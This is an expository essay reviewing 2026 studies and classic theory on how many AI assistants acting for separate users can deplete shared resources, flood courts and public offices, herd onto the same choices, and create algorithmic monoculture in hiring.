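A token budget is gone by the morning whatever anyone does, whereas the trout pond can last for ever or be ruined in a season. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a reserve of the second kind. Four copies of a model each managed a small electricity producer that had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled each round by

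r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the rate of renewal. An empty reserve cannot renew itself and a full one has no room for more. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4.

The four producers together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve every round. The experimenters changed only r, setting the fastest possible renewal at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each model had ten runs of 24 rounds in each condition.

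When renewal could cover demand, all three models kept the reserve at a healthy level. When demand exceeded the maximum renewal rate, even by 10%, all three drew the reserve down too far. When demand was 20% above that rate, 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve at some point. Nearly all the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run and affected the same agents that had caused it.

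A small cut in demand would have been enough to sustain the reserve. In the harshest condition, demand exceeded the fastest renewal by 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh for each producer, less than 5% of what each used at night. The agents could switch off some of their demand, and their instructions included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for everyone.

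Self-interest does not fully explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would drain it, much as the models did. These rates compound, so service ten rounds away is worth 60% of today's at the higher rate and 35% at the lower. The groups behaved as impatient users would, although the experiment cannot show whether the cause was impatience, poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve renewed itself.

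The agents also lacked every institution that Ostrom found in successful communities. They could not talk, see what the others had taken or agree on a limit. The experiment therefore indicates what separate assistants do when a group has no means of governing a resource, but not how they would affect a group that does.

### When more capable agents help

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the reserve. In the harshest condition, a setting that made the models reason for longer cut the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10% with Gemini, but made no significant difference with GPT or Grok.

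Scarcity may determine whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to claim one of a limited number of places. When there were places for more than about half of them, groups of varied models that learned from experience hardly ever overloaded the resource. With fewer places, these groups overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run cheap, identical software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should run varied software that learns.

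The ratio of places to agents is an attractive guide because a planner can know it in advance. But the comparison between the simplest agents and the learning agents is less even than it looks. The simplest agents were weighted coins with odds set to the exact ratio, so with two places for seven agents, each would claim a place with a probability of two in seven. The learning agents knew neither the number of places nor the number of rivals. They may have done poorly under scarcity as much because they didn't know the capacity as because they were more sophisticated. They were also very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters.

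Johnson also reports that some agents benefited greatly from the chaos. When the resource had only one place, it was overloaded in about 92% of rounds, and the most successful agents won 84% of rounds. But agents won a point for staying away from an overloaded resource, so most of those wins came from going without, and an agent that never claimed a place would have won about 92% of the time.

Larger models have the same problem. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put three or four commercial models in a similar game with one or two places. The larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by weighted coin flips would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places. The runs with larger and smaller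 models differed in other ways too, so size may not be the only reason. Another is that agents that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice, like drivers who all switch roads after the same traffic report.

In *Worse Together*, teams of Opus 5, generally the more capable of the two Claude models, finished more than twice as much valuable work on the token budget as teams of Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, with all the facts together, they did clearly worse than the Sonnet 5 teams. Opus 5 agents put their extra effort into finding patients later slots, when the patients needed somebody else's slot that day.

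Capability seems to help most when there is enough of the resource for everyone, or when the agents have an order of priority for meeting needs. Otherwise, a more capable agent may just pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The order of priority therefore matters, and in public life it is usually up to the group to set it.

### Officials' attention

The town clerk's ten hours are a common-pool resource too, as is the time of judges, ombudsmen and planning officers. For this kind of resource, there is evidence from outside the laboratory. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories, many of them written by language models, and stopped taking submissions for a while. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) points out that courts cannot do the same. Federal courts in the United States cannot decline cases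 wholesale, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships.

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer had accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, but their share reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. They filed about 23,000 suits a year between 2005 and 2022 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The growth was concentrated in areas where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit and civil rights, and was almost absent in patent and securities cases.

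Each case also made more work. By mid-2025, these cases added 158% more entries to a court's records in their first 180 days than they had on average before AI. An AI-text detector flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, but only one of 800 from before the technology spread.

Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that even their descriptive case is too strong. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debt was growing, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The share of people without lawyers had already risen from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, without AI. AI detectors also make mistakes, especially on writing by non-native speakers. These are good reasons to doubt that AI accounts for the whole increase, but they explain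 less well why growth accelerated in 2024 and 2025 and was strongest where a chatbot is most useful, although economic hardship would also produce more consumer-debt cases.

Evidence from other institutions is broader but weaker. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, and found 84. In 87% of them, the main mechanism was people using a language model to write text that they then submitted themselves. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

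The collection includes objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, comments on environmental assessments in Germany and responses to local plans in Britain, which set out where developers may build. Schmitz and colleagues included only cases that somebody had already blamed on AI, so they cannot estimate how common the problem is or how much of each surge AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures on volume over time, and in some of those the volume began rising before ChatGPT.

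Smaller offices report the same thing. About half the emails to one British MP's office now involve AI in some form (EconoTimes, *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload*, 2026, citing the *Guardian*). A Welsh council noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, 2026). This is close to the one-page limit that would have solved Ana and Ben's problem, but it is only a request, so each of them would still do better by ignoring it.

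### Access and congestion

More submissions are not bad in themselves, because many people who were entitled to a benefit or had a fair objection used to give up when the form was too hard. A service that depended on them giving up was already failing them. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain such obstacles, and that Britain's benefits department bases its budget on past take-up.

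However, the effort of writing also carried information, because people were more likely to write when they had a serious complaint. Suppose 100 residents have a serious complaint and 900 have a mild one. When a proper letter takes an evening, 80 people with serious complaints and 90 with mild ones write, so the clerk gets 170 letters and reads them all. When an assistant can write the letter in five minutes, 95 people with serious complaints and 630 with mild ones write. This helps 15 more people with serious complaints to write, but if the clerk still has time for only 170 letters and picks them at random, she reads about 22 serious ones, down from 80.

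The same problem arises with job applications. An employer could once take a carefully tailored letter as a sign that the applicant really wanted the job, but cannot do so if every applicant sends one. In both examples, people who write only when it matters lose the advantage that effort used to give them.

If the clerk could read all 725 letters, or reliably find the serious ones, the new arrangement would be better for everyone with a serious complaint. The value of wider access therefore depends heavily on how the institution handles it. So far there is little sign of a gain in the courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that people without lawyers won no more often than before, and that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to be dismissed. Georgetown Law reads the figures more hopefully, since people without lawyers now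 lose slightly less often than before ChatGPT and settle slightly more. Both findings could be true if AI helps some people settle decent claims and encourages others to bring hopeless ones. Errors also add to the load. One database recorded 52 rulings on improper use of AI in a single month, up from two in the same month a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

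Governments responded explicitly to AI in just over half of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 14 they made submitting harder. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In 21 they introduced AI tools of their own, and in 13 they made small changes to the service's design. The strain has been moderate so far, and Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to keep most services from being overwhelmed.

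Measures that protect an office from being overloaded may not preserve the public's influence on it. A fee or a compulsory appointment is quick to introduce, but it deters poorer people first, including some with serious complaints. In Germany and Japan, officials dismissed responses to public consultations in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked some senders by their internet address. Schmitz and colleagues say that these measures appear effective, and they do reduce the workload. Dismissing responses together was reasonable if a few people had sent thousands of near-identical ones. But if thousands of people had each used an assistant to express a view they really held, their participation had no effect on the consultation.

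Officials could preserve more of the gain in access by using AI tools themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise, give different kinds of comment different weights, publish those weights and document how they dealt with each objection. Publishing the weights matters because whoever sets them decides whose letters count. Grouping by issue can also bring out details that are lost in measuring sentiment, which British officials have tried on responses to local plans. If the clerk only had a count of supporters and opponents, she would know that 4,000 people dislike the sale of the wood but not that one of them has found the mistake in the drainage survey.

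## Assistants that react alike to the same signal

If the clerk never finds the letter that points out the mistake in the drainage survey, the damage depends partly on how the mistake spreads among residents who are all thinking sensibly. They may copy one another, or they may respond to the survey in the same way without seeing what anyone else does. Both count as herding, but a town would have to deal with them differently.

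### Copying other people

Suppose the council puts up a board where residents write, one after another, whether they think the survey is sound. The survey is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each resident has a private impression of it that is right 70% of the time. The first resident writes her impression. The second writes the same thing if his impression matches hers. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin to decide what to write.

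Suppose the first two residents both wrote "sound". The third resident's own impression is that the survey is unsound. But the first entry certainly came from a favourable impression and the second probably did, so her best guess is "sound" and she writes that. The fourth resident learns nothing from her entry, because she would have written it whatever her own impression was. So he and everyone after him are in the same position she was.

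Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade, in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information. By their formulas, the board ends up in a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. If a hundred or so residents had written down their impressions separately and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

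Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information favouring restaurant B. The other diner arrives first and picks A, which started with a slightly better reputation, and all 100 eat there. The second diner acts reasonably in following the first, but doing so hides her own information from the other 98. This is an externality, and Banerjee shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else chose. A secret ballot keeps all voters from seeing one another's choices, though opinion polls partly reveal them.

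Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the information of the first few people. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a modest piece of public news can overturn one. People would also correct a wrong cascade if they could see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices. If the council published a corrected survey, the board would probably reverse its decision quickly. So a cascade can easily produce a bad decision, but it is less likely to cause lasting disempowerment.

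Some economists doubt that herds are common, because people in markets can choose how much to invest, which reveals more of what they know than a yes or no, and because prices also carry information. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds can still form under these conditions if investors don't have to act in a fixed order. A yes-or-no vote has no price and no halfway option, so both objections would have less force there.

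AI agents can copy each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents read the lyrics of unfamiliar songs and recommend the ones they liked. They ran several separate populations of agents on each of 13 models. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and this shifted their choices compared with agents who could not. The shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, or four times when the songs were also ranked by popularity. When songs were ranked, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

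Models that reason before answering were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. The comparison with people is loose because the people downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics. The agents also saw a running count of earlier choices, which an assistant talking privately to one resident would not normally see.

### Giving a public signal too much weight

People can also rely too heavily on a shared source without seeing anyone else's choice. In the model that Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, proposed, each person wants to be right but also wants to be close to what others do. Each has a private signal and sees a public one, and the weight they give to the public signal is

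α / (α + (1 − r)β)

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) If the two signals are equally precise and people care only about being right, each gets half the weight. With r at 0.5, the public signal gets two-thirds. It has become a guide to other people's behaviour as well as to the facts, so any error in it has more influence than it should.

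Residents can still be better off with the survey than without it. When the public and private signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, the average squared error is 0.56 of what it would be with private signals alone. If people weighted the signals ideally, it would be 0.50. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that making the public signal more precise can do harm in this model only if that signal is more than eight times as noisy as the private one. A professional survey, or an assistant's summary of it, will rarely be that much worse than a resident's own impression.

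*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) adds that the harm depends on whether society benefits when people act alike. It also shows that when people gain by acting differently from one another, they have reason to rely more on their private information. Drivers choosing between two roads gain by acting differently, but their assistants may all respond to a public traffic message in the same way and send them down the same road.

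### One sentence of warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every morning for 60 simulated days. If n of the N drivers take a road, each of them spends

20 + 80n/N

minutes on it. With 25 drivers on each road, everybody takes 60 minutes. If all 50 take the same one, they need 100.

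All the agents were copies of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. Each received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the last five days, and an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate or see each other's choices. Only the daily broadcast differed between groups. The first group got no broadcast, the second got both roads' travel times from the day before, and the third got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth got the same tip plus a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

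| Broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) | Average share taking the previously less crowded road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% |
| Travel times for both roads | 71 | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% |

The tip worked nearly as well as having every driver toss a coin, which would give an average of 60.8 minutes. The warning added about half an hour. Around 96% of the agents settled on one road and stayed there, apparently because each expected the others to move to the empty one. Since they all stayed, that forecast was wrong every day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten of these runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every one.

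At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road spends 95.2 minutes. Any one of those 47 drivers who switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes, so this split is not a Nash equilibrium. The even split is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched roads would take 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

The warned agents on the crowded road were therefore serving their own users badly. In the cases of Ana and Ben's forty-page letters and the households at the trout pond, the assistants gave each user good advice, but the combined effect was bad. An honest assistant that left the final choice to its user could still make the road agents' mistake, because an honest forecast can be wrong.

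A better assistant would fix the problem for any one driver, but giving everyone the same improvement at once might only move the crowd. Something like this happened on day 31, when plain travel times replaced the tip and warning. At least 96% of the agents took the emptier road that morning, which filled it, and the average trip still took between 94 and 100 minutes. The agents spread out after that, and the average trip took 67 to 74 minutes between days 36 and 50.

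### Bias and variation

The average travel time depends on the share of drivers, f, who take the road that was less crowded the day before. Over many days it is

60 + 160 × [(average of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures a steady bias towards one choice, and the second measures how much the group's response changes from day to day. Both have to be small. If everyone took the previously emptier road on half the days and nobody did on the others, the average of f would be one half, but every trip would take 100 minutes.

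Nearly all the delay came from bias, both under the warning and with no broadcast, although the traffic looked completely different in the two cases. With no broadcast, agents abandoned whichever road had just been slow, so almost the whole group changed roads every morning. Taking the emptier road 96% of the time causes as much delay as taking it 4% of the time. With travel times for both roads, bias added about six minutes and variation about five. With the tip alone, bias added less than half a minute and variation about four minutes.

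The formula also helps explain a surprising result from groups in which only some agents got the warning and the rest got travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Agents that saw travel times chose the emptier road too often, while warned agents avoided it, so a few warned agents offset the others' bias.

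### Which groups got stuck

The warning moved Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same direction, but added only about three minutes to Haiku's trips and about five to Flash's. It made both groups more biased against the emptier road but also less variable, and these two effects partly cancelled out. Neither group settled permanently on one road.

Turning on reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini reduced the average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to 70 or 75, depending on the reasoning setting. But smarter agents won't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning level, and the tip alone was enough to cause this. Luna usually explained its choices by saying that other drivers would switch or crowd a road. If all the agents reason one step further and stop at the same step, they still end up on the same road.

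People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants for twelve groups of 20 and paid them a bonus for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when given travel times and 61.8 when given the tip and warning, about the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Some participants consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, while most of the AI agents had similar tendencies. This variety probably helped the human groups stay balanced, although the experiment did not test its effect separately.

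Another 240 people played in groups that also contained agents, all with the tip and warning. The table shows average travel times in minutes.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

When 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents' trip takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40, which is close to what happened. The people benefited without needing to understand the agents. They guessed that agents made up 63% of the group when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They tended to leave a road after a slow day and stay after a fast one, and by the end nearly all of them were on the road the agents avoided.

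With ten agents, the group average hardly changed, but the agents lost more than nine minutes a day compared with the other drivers. If these had been real commuters, the ones who delegated the decision would have lost that time. They might also have noticed and stopped delegating, which the agents in the experiment could not do.

### When everyone hears the same good news

The agents on the roads were reacting to a bad forecast, but accurate information can also cause crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to complete before a deadline, using either of two computing services. Service A had failed and recovered, but the official status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as unavailable.

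The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, neither of two models tried A in any of 1,152 decisions before the researchers explained that a failed service could come back. After that, the share of agents that tried it ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending largely on the layout of the report.

In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round left. A could complete six jobs and B two, so eight could still finish. Every agent saw a correct record that A had just served a request. Four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A, and six jobs finished, or very slightly more with Luna. When all the others chose A, an agent had a six-in-nine chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.88 jobs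 on average.

Sharing the record could still be very useful, since Sol completed only 2.12 jobs without it. The record solved the problem of finding the service, but not of deciding who should use it.

Agents that receive the same text will choose A with the same probability. If that probability were 74%, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most they could expect without dividing the work. But telling all the agents that nine of them were competing did not reliably bring them closer to 74%. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna moved towards A with one report layout and away from it with the other. An extra fact or instruction that every agent receives can change what the group does, but it gives no agent a reason to act differently from the rest.

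A number without any explanation worked better for some models. When each Sol agent got a different random number, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 without numbers. To test whether this was because the numbers differed between agents, the researchers reused them but gave all nine members of a group the same one. Almost as many requests went to A with different numbers (158 of 216) as with shared ones (160), but groups with shared numbers completed only 5.12 jobs. Sol tended to choose B when its number was high, so a few agents in each group chose B when their numbers differed, but either none or most did when they shared a number.

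Gemini also did better with different numbers, but they had no effect on Haiku and almost none on Luna. Haiku needed an explicit rule, such as "go to B if your number is below 0.22". Crowding was harmless when only six jobs remained or when there was another round to finish the jobs, so a group that always agrees does not necessarily have a problem.

Language models have trouble giving different answers even in very simple tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people and pairs of models to name things such as a letter or a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When different answers earned a reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time and the people only 3.5%. Pairing different models or making their output more random reduced the matches, but people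 still matched less often.

### From roads to public decisions

These results apply most directly to public services with limited capacity. If the council announces that Thursday's session on the wood has the most free places, thousands of assistants may recommend Thursday, or they may all advise against it because they predict a rush. Unlike a road, though, a session can take bookings, so a resident with a confirmed place doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

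A vote on selling the wood has no known best split, whereas two roads work best with half the drivers on each. If the survey is right that building would cause floods, 12,000 votes against the sale could be an excellent result. Agreement among residents with similar assistants is a reason to check what they all relied on, but showing that they were wrong would take separate evidence.

Forecasts about other people matter in both cases. Suppose 6,500 residents oppose the sale and 5,500 support it, and a good poll predicts that it will fail. Opponents ask their assistants whether it is worth voting, and each assistant truthfully replies that the sale will probably fail even if they don't. If a fifth of the opponents stay at home and every supporter votes, the sale goes through by 5,500 votes to 5,200. This is only a possibility, because supporters who expect to lose might stay at home too, and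 many people vote out of duty. The human drivers also give some reason for optimism, because they reacted differently to the same warning. But they had 40 days to learn, and the wood can be sold only once.

The road experiment also shows how much power the writer of a shared message has, since changing the broadcast redirected nearly the whole group within a day. That power makes mistakes easy to correct if residents can see that a message is causing trouble and have it changed, but it threatens self-government if one company or official controls the message and nobody else can alter it. The simulated drivers had no way to request a different broadcast, so the experiment cannot show which of these outcomes a town should expect.

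Warning a quarter of the drivers shortened the average trip, but sending residents different messages would be an awkward remedy in politics, because Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding requires that citizens have equal opportunities to learn about a decision. The random numbers suggest a better approach, in which everyone gets the same facts and only what each person does with them varies. Suppose the drainage survey has 300 pages and 3,000 residents are each willing to check one. If every assistant suggests the summary page, the other 299 go unchecked. If each assistant picks a page at random, and tells its user so, about ten people will read the page with the mistake.

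## When everyone uses the same better adviser

Choosing pages at random works because the residents read different pages. But if one assistant could check all 300 pages better than any resident, it would seem sensible for everyone to rely on it. Researchers have studied this kind of shared reliance mostly in hiring. They call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, after the practice of planting a single crop, and they call the opposite a polyculture.

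Relying on one shared adviser, like planting one crop everywhere, risks a disaster that hits everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than each adviser it replaces.

### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can use its own human recruiter, who ranks the candidates independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

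The result needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Take two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about who is best. The top candidate in either ranking must still be worth more, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

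The first condition makes a second opinion valuable. Suppose a committee has hired the top person on its list and has another post to fill. It can hire the second person on that list, or it can meet again the next day, make a fresh list and hire the best person still available. If the person already hired is also at the top of the fresh list, the committee hires the second person on it, who is as good on average as the second person on the old list. If someone else is at the top, the committee hires that person, who is better on average than a second choice. So making a fresh list is at least as good on average as using the old one, and better when the top name changes.

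According to the theorem, whenever both conditions hold, there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both firms use it, the two people hired are worth less in total than if both firms had used their recruiters.

### A worked example

Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. A lower factor means greater accuracy. Let the factor be 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

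| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A recruiter puts A first 57.1% of the time and B first 28.6% of the time, so the first person hired is worth 0.571 + 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.714 on average. With the algorithm, the average value is 0.736.

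If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second person on the same list. A and C are equally likely to be second, so this person is worth exactly 0.5 on average, and total welfare is 1.236.

If both firms use recruiters, the second firm's result depends on who has already gone:

- If A has gone (57.1% of the time), the second recruiter puts B ahead of C two times in three, and the hire is worth 0.333 on average.
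- If B has gone (28.6%), the recruiter puts A ahead of C 76.2% of the time, and the hire is worth 0.762.
- If C has gone (14.3%), the recruiter puts A ahead of B two times in three, and the hire is worth 0.833.

The weighted average is 0.527, which brings total welfare to 1.241. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the first hire improves by 0.022 and the second gets worse by 0.027. The algorithm puts A last 12.7% of the time, in which case neither firm hires her, while two recruiters both miss her only 11.6% of the time.

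The next table shows what a firm can expect on average, given that it is equally likely to hire first or second.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 0.638 | 0.618 |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms use it and get 0.618 each, though they would have got 0.621 if both had used their recruiters. This is the same trap as Ana and Ben's forty-page submissions. If only one firm went back to its recruiter, it would lose 0.022 when it hired first and gain only 0.015 when it hired second, because a rival with the algorithm is more likely to have taken the best person already.

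The total is highest, at 1.253, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter.

The loss in this example is small, about half a percent compared with two recruiters, and it occurs only if the algorithm's factor is between roughly 0.45 and 0.468. If the factor is higher, the algorithm is so little better than a recruiter that only one firm would use it. If it is lower, both firms use the algorithm and do better than they would with two recruiters. The theorem therefore concerns advisers that are slightly better than the ones they replace, and a much better shared adviser can easily be worth having.

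Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example with three candidates, and a difference of only 0.001 per firm (0.551 against 0.552) in one with three firms. Some ways of modelling mistakes remove the effect. In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking is made by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first candidate is hired, the second name on the shared ranking is as good a choice as the top name on a new one, so firms lose nothing by sharing. In another case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better to share its rival's ranking than to get an equally accurate one of its own.

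A small loss can matter to a group that is trying to govern itself, because small losses are hard to notice. Each firm can see that the algorithm outperforms its recruiter but can't see the better candidate whom both firms missed.

### How large the loss can be

The price of anarchy is the best achievable total welfare divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the example, it is about 1.014 (1.253 divided by 1.236). *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that it never exceeds 2 in a much broader version of the model. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The broader version allows any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advisers, and firms may have access to different advisers.

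The proof compares the people hired in an equilibrium with the people the firms would have hired under the best possible choice of advisers. A person in the second group is "snatched" if, in the equilibrium, an earlier firm hires them before their intended firm's turn, and "available" otherwise.

If the snatched people account for at least half the value of the best outcome, the equilibrium is at least half as good, because it includes all of them. If not, the available people account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the adviser it would have used in the best outcome and get its available person or someone higher on the list. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be doing at least that well, which again gives at least half the best total.

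The step about "someone higher on the list" needs an assumption, because a person higher on the list might be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues require every adviser to be stochastically consistent, meaning that for any two candidates and any order of the others, the adviser is at least as likely to rank the two correctly as incorrectly. Most standard models of random error meet this requirement, including the Mallows model in the example.

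Systematic bias can break this guarantee. If an adviser may be up to 1.25 times as likely to put some pair of candidates in the wrong order as in the right one, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from 2 to about 2.6. If it may be twice as likely, the limit is 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, though the example behind this result is deliberately unrealistic. In it, a shared adviser always finds one star candidate and then lists all the worthless ones.

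A limit of 2 is less reassuring for the town than it sounds, because it compares the firms' choices only with the best use of the advisers they have. If every available assistant repeats the mistake in the drainage survey, switching between them achieves nothing. The price of anarchy is then 1, its best possible value, even though the town makes a terrible decision.

The limit also covers losses that don't come from monoculture. To show that a loss of nearly half is possible, Kleinberg and colleagues use a market in which all the firms share one adviser in equilibrium but would all share a different one in the best outcome. The firms' loss comes from choosing the wrong adviser.

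### People whom every employer turns down

These totals all leave out the effects on candidates. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single employer that uses an arbitrary rule usually wrongs nobody. For example, its algorithm might mark down graduates of a particular college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. The employer loses some good staff, and the graduates apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses that algorithm, the same mistake shuts the graduates out of much of working life. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion and argue that it needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

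They would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring or lending, but they doubt that this would be enough, since rival companies often train on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people. It measured how often every model in a set failed the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. Models trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples of the same population, although they were no less accurate on average. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. In image tests, models built on a common foundation failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch.

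Hedden and Raghavan, who helped prove the original theorem, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the exclusion objection fails. Their main reply is that a shared ranking doesn't change the number of jobs. If there are three candidates and two jobs, one candidate goes without a job however the firms choose. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up. More people would miss out under monoculture if every firm kept a fixed pass mark, but then the firms would be filling fewer jobs, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

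Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, had already shown the same thing for markets with many firms, in which the pass mark adjusts until every job is filled. In their model, monoculture is better for applicants on average. An applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them and can take the job they most want, whereas under polyculture applicants more often end up at a firm lower on their list. But monoculture changes who goes unhired, since it is more likely to turn away someone whom fully informed firms would have hired.

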